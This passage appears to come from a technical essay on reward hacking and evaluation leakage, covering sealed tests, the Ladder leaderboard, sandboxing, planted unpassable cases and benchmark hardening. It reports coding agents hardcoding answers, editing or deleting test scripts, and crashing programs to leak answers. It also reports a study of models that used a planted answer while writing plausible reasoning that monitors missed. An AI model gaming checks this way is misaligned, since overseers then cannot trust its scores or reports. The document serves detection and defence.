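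The size of the sealed test also limits which differences it can detect. If a result counts only when the difference is twice its standard error, and each candidate answers a separate set of questions, it takes about 90 questions to distinguish C's 60% from B's 74% and about 4,000 to distinguish A's 72% from B's 74%. A small sealed test can reveal a large exploit, but choices between similarly accurate systems still depend on development scores.

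Much of the work is also wasted. In the earlier example of a search with a one-in-500 exploit, about 570 of 1,000 attempts, on average, would come after the exploit appeared, and no legitimate program among them could replace it. The waste can spread beyond one loop, because other researchers may adopt a method that appears to win. Wang and colleagues warn that benchmarks misdirect research in this way when a method scores well for reasons unrelated to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

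Hiding the test questions protects against a candidate that has learned particular answers, but not against one that exploits the scorer. Padding explanations to please a judge, for example, works on hidden questions too. SWE-bench never shows its tests to the model, yet the nine-line file passes nearly all of them because it changes the reported results.

A sealed test also becomes another development set if developers see C's score of 60, go back to the loop and keep trying new winners on the same test. Public benchmarks are especially prone to this, because many companies test each new model on the same questions and can see one another's scores.

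## Closing the leaks and checking the winners

A sealed final test can't bring back good candidates that a loop has already discarded, so developers also need defences at the earlier steps. Hardening the environment removed most of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark, but METR's requests not to cheat made little difference. Most defences also have drawbacks, usually the loss of useful feedback or a stricter check that rejects some honest solutions.

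### What a candidate can reach

The deliberate crash in the Meta-Agent Challenge worked because the candidate program ran in the same container as the answers. A safer service would run the program in a separate container, give it only the number and text of each question, and pass its predictions to a separate grader that holds the answers, so a crash would not leak them. This takes some engineering and a little running time.

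In Lu and colleagues' design, a secret code unlocks the test questions. This keeps the proposer away from them, but the candidate program still runs on them. If the test records also contained the answers, the program could return those without solving the questions.

A service can also replace error text with a fixed code such as "crashed", "timed out" or "wrong format". On its own this is a weaker defence, because a program that can see an answer may still signal it through the kind of failure it causes. Fixed codes also make ordinary bugs slower to fix. One compromise is to return full error text on a few practice questions with public answers, and codes on everything else.

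Wahi now runs evaluations in a fresh workspace with no old result files and no file tools, which lowered the contract agent's score from 100% to 68.1%. Removing tools can break prompts that assume them, as the four timed-out cases showed. Below the instruction to read a reference file, the proposer added a line telling the agent not to use tools it didn't have, which fixed two of the four. The other two passed only after the line was moved to the top of the section and changed to say that it took priority.

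Blocking the network is harder, because some tasks need it. Lu and colleagues' system scans the Python files in the proposer's workspace for forbidden imports and connections, and in science it allows 2,500 web searches in each phase. A scan like this finds only the patterns on its list. Blocking one site at a time has the same weakness. When Poolside blocked GitHub, its model turned to package registries and web archives. Blocking everything except a few named addresses is safer, but it also cuts off documentation that an honest agent would use.

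In Wahi's loop, the proposer can't reach the environment. One coordinating agent runs the evaluations and edits the prompt. Three other models diagnose failures, draft changes and review the drafts, with no tools, file access or memory of earlier rounds. They see the training cases, so only the held-out cases are hidden from them.

### How much the scores give away

Even a clean environment has to return a score, and scores leak. Limiting submissions stopped the exploits by Anthropic's agents only when the limit was about ten. The Ladder, the leaderboard that Blum and Hardt propose, allows unlimited submissions but reports a new best only if it beats the last reported score by a set margin. They state the rule for error rates, where lower is better. For accuracy it works as follows:

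1. Choose a margin, for example 2 points.
2. Score the new candidate on the hidden questions and keep the result private.
3. If the result beats the last reported score by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and report it.
4. Otherwise, report the last score again.

In an invented run with a 2-point margin, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Private result | Must exceed | Reported score |
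|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | nothing | 62% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 64.4% | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 66% | 64% |
| 6 | 66.9% | 66% | 66% |

Submission 5 was 1.4 points better than submission 3, but the proposer doesn't see the gain. Small gains still count eventually if the proposer keeps building on them, because the Ladder compares each result with the last reported score.

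On 1,000 questions, one changed prediction moves the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so a proposer that tries answers one at a time will usually see no change. The majority vote of random programs also works less well. Among 100 random programs, only about five on average set a new record (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 is 5.2), and the margin hides some of those. The proposer therefore has a handful of useful programs to combine, instead of the 100 that exact scores would have given it.

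The guarantee follows from how little the proposer learns. Between increases every reply is the same, so the course of a search depends only on when the reported score rose and to what value. With a 2-point margin it can rise at most about 50 times. This limits the number of different candidates that the proposer could ever submit, and Hoeffding's inequality can then cover all of them at once. After k submissions on n examples, the reported best is off by an amount of order at most

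$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

while exact scores can be off by an amount of order √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of lower order than √(log k / n), even for candidates fixed in advance. The constants are large. With 100 submissions and a 2-point margin, the proof needs roughly 100,000 hidden examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the reported best is within 7 points of the truth.

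A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so they also give a version that calculates the margin from the results. It uses the standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the best so far, compared question by question. If exactly one of the two is right on 80 of 1,000 questions, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points, and the new candidate must be right on at least 45 of those 80 to get a new score. This margin shrinks when the two candidates' answers are nearly identical, so it protects less well than a fixed one against a proposer that changes a few answers at a time.

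They tested this version against the majority-vote attack on 4,000 random labels, with the attacker combining only the submissions that raised the reported score. The score was inflated no more than it would be by picking the best of the same number of random guesses. On the 1,785 submissions from the real photo-quality contest, this version barely changed the rankings. In the top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped on the final leaderboard, and fifth to seventh changed order on the public one. A statistical test could not separate most of the top ten from the winner anyway.

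The Ladder suits a contest better than an evolutionary search, which needs to compare candidates that aren't the best so far. It also doesn't stop exploits with a large effect, because padding that lifts a pass rate from 23% to 80% will clear any sensible margin.

Coarse scores would do little harm if good proposers didn't need fine ones. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, runs with longer gaps between evaluation calls, and longer runs in general, ended with better programs, while the number of calls had little relation to program quality. Lu and colleagues conclude that successful agents "probe the scorer sparingly". But better programs may have caused some of the longer gaps, because a program that samples many answers takes longer to evaluate and the service ran only one evaluation at a time. The results therefore don't show that rationing scores would be harmless. Testing this would require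 rationing the scores for some runs of a model and not for others.

### Choosing a winner

Wahi's loop runs the original prompt on every case, then splits the cases into fixed training and held-out parts with the same share of passes. After each round, the coordinating agent reads only the overall held-out pass rate, not the individual failures.

With four to eight held-out cases, the held-out score is mostly luck. A prompt that would pass 60% of all cases passes at least seven of eight about 11% of the time, and all four of four 13% of the time. A prompt that would pass 80% passes five or fewer of eight about 20% of the time. Even on Wahi's largest suite, the held-out gain of 10.5 points is only two more passes out of 19.

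The loop warns of overfitting when the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't. If a change helps by giving each held-out case a 5% chance of turning from a fail into a pass, the score on a set of eight will stay the same about two times in three, so many of the warnings would be about real improvements. Wahi compares held-out sets of this size to a smoke alarm and uses no held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

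Test cases that no honest agent can pass are an easier way to detect copied answers. The full-stop case that exposed the contract agent was an accident, but Wahi now recommends planting one such case in each suite. In a suite of 47, an honest agent can then pass at most 46, and a perfect score triggers an audit before the loop accepts the result. The method works however the agent got the answers, including by routes nobody has thought of.

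An agent that copies only some answers won't get a perfect score, so developers should check the planted cases as well as the total. If an agent copies on a random quarter of cases, one planted case exposes it 25% of the time and five expose it 76% of the time. Detection may be more likely than this in practice, since agents probably look for answers most when a task makes no sense, as Wahi's did. The planted cases should stay out of the proposer's feedback, because there they act as faulty tests, and the proposer may damage the prompt trying to satisfy them. Planted cases also can't detect exploits that involve no stored answers, such as padding.

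A reviewing model may approve a bad change because the text sounds convincing, so Wahi runs mechanical checks first. A program rejects any change that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the diagnosing model asks for a restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's format. The reviewing model can't overrule a rejection. When it approves a change that passed the checks, the loop reruns the training cases and drops the change if the pass rate falls.

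Over about fifty rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an unpassable case | 1 |

The mechanical checks' clearest successes were the three file-reading instructions. Only the rerun caught the six falls in pass rate, which both those checks and the reviewing model had missed. In the worst case, a suite dropped from 88.9% to 33.3%. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the proposer's written guidance allowed three new examples per round, while the check allowed one. Wahi says elsewhere that a person caught the placeholder.

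A rejected proposer gets up to three attempts and remembers the objections to its earlier drafts, so it may learn what this reviewer accepts instead of how to improve the prompt. Wahi acknowledges this risk.

The checks use very little computation. In the one run with a full token count, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing took about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while running the 100 cases took about 45 million.

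Mechanical checks can't distinguish a memorised rule from a legitimate one. Wahi's test is whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the suite. The Ohio rule from the first example would fail. A 12-month limit on contract terms would pass if it came from a published standard, but not if the proposer had inferred it from three failed cases, even though the wording might be identical. The reviewing model has to make this judgement, and it can be wrong.

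### Auditing the finished work

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking after an agent has finished. The researchers gave 154 hard programming problems to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent worked in a folder with some of the tests and the script that ran them, and could edit both. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and recorded changes to the test files. They also asked several language models to judge the final code, then reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

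The counts in this table follow from the percentages and totals that they published.

| Method | Solutions flagged | Of which reward hacks | Known hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 | 7 | 7 of 14 |
| Detecting edits to test files | 6 | 1 | 13 of 14 |
| GPT-5 as judge (OpenAI and Anthropic agents only) | 12 | 9 | 2 of 11 |

The held-out tests flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of the 14 flagged solutions were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Another three were partial solutions that relied on a shortcut that worked on many inputs but not all. The held-out tests missed four hacks that passed every test and three that failed even the visible ones, so an auditor who looks only at successful runs would overlook some attempts to cheat.

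Google's agent was the only one to edit test files. Five times it deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. Once it changed the script, which the researchers counted as a hack even though the solution was correct. The detector worked as intended, but the agents in this experiment usually hacked by hardcoding answers, which doesn't change the test files.

GPT-5 did best, but on very little evidence. Only four of the hacks it could have found were on problems with clear specifications. GPT-5 found all four and GPT-3.5 Turbo found none. With so few cases, GPT-5's true miss rate could still be as high as about one half. Gabor and colleagues also mainly reviewed cases that at least one method had flagged, so a hack that every method failed to flag wouldn't count as a miss. METR, whose tasks are more complex, reported the same share of misses (16.7%) and more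 false alarms (4.6% against 1%).

Most of the other hacks were on nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. It is hard to say what counts as cheating on such problems. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the hacks in ImpossibleBench corrected a wrong test, which a developer might want.

The judges saw only the problem and the finished code, so they could not have caught a fix that an agent copied from a project's history, which looks like any other fix. An auditor that reads the whole session, as Lu and colleagues' does, can see the copying if the session record shows it.

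Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in which the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to use this answer while writing what looked like an ordinary solution. In one case, the working reached a wrong intermediate result and then switched to the planted answer at the end.

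A much larger model that read this reasoning for signs of cheating reached an F1 score of about 0.7 on mathematics. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hacks a monitor finds with the share of its flags that are right.) On programming problems, a monitor scored below 0.1, even though the prompt, which contained a solution, told the model being monitored not to cheat and to say so if it used the solution.

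Wang and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on the content of a model's reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at several points, force the model to answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the reward. In an invented example, a model that solves a problem honestly might be right 10% of the time after a fifth of its reasoning and 80% after four-fifths, while a model that takes the answer from the prompt might be right every time after a fifth. The check averages the success rate over the length of the reasoning and flags a model whose average is higher than it was before training. Its F1 was nearly 1.0 on mathematics and 0.6 on code, compared with 0.7 and below 0.1 for the monitors in the same experiments.

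This test has limits. An honest model also answers easy questions early, and one of the small models learned to cheat without writing any reasoning, so there was none to cut off. The researchers planted the loopholes and tested only mathematics and short programs. The test would be much harder to apply to an agent that works for hours and cheats through its actions, and outsiders usually can't cut off a commercial model's reasoning.

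### Attacking a benchmark before the models do

Developers can also look for exploits in a benchmark before they use it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first told three frontier models to find shortcuts in 1,968 terminal tasks, without showing them the checking code. The models passed 323 (16%) by cheating. Unlike the models that Lu and colleagues asked, these were willing to look for exploits on request, possibly because the request was worded differently.

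They then automated the repairs. In each round, one model attacks the task and another patches the checking code to block whatever worked. A third model tries to solve the task honestly, and the loop keeps the patch only if that model succeeds. The attacker can read the checking code, so a weaker model can find exploits that a stronger one might miss without that access. A patch to code that several tasks share applies to all of them.

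Gemini 3 Flash did the attacking and patching, and the researchers tested the results against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks using known exploits | 50% | 39% |
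| Terminal-Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the loop's final version rejected every honest solution along with the exploits. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the third model there with a fixed reference solution. The reference didn't use the standard method for submitting GPU code, so it still passed after the patches blocked that method. The repair loop is itself a development loop, and it could easily raise its score by rejecting everything. The researchers then had a model relax the two over-strict defences, which raised the pass rate for honest solutions to 98% and let no exploits through. The KernelBench figures come from a single task, although the other tasks use the same checking code.

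On Terminal-Bench, the pass rates for known exploits and for honest solutions both fell by about 11 points. Some of the new checks were too narrow. In a task about debugging a statistical model, one patch compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. It blocked the cheats but also rejected solutions that used a slightly different, reasonable formula.

The loop can only block exploits that its attacker finds. On one KernelBench task, attackers that could read the checking code found an exploit twice, after 49 attempts without access had missed it. People have devised other exploits that the models still miss. The BenchJack researchers found new exploits after applying their own patches, so a repaired benchmark probably needs to be attacked again whenever stronger models appear.

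Some tasks cannot be fixed by patching. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no check that runs there can verify that the agent overwrote the file.
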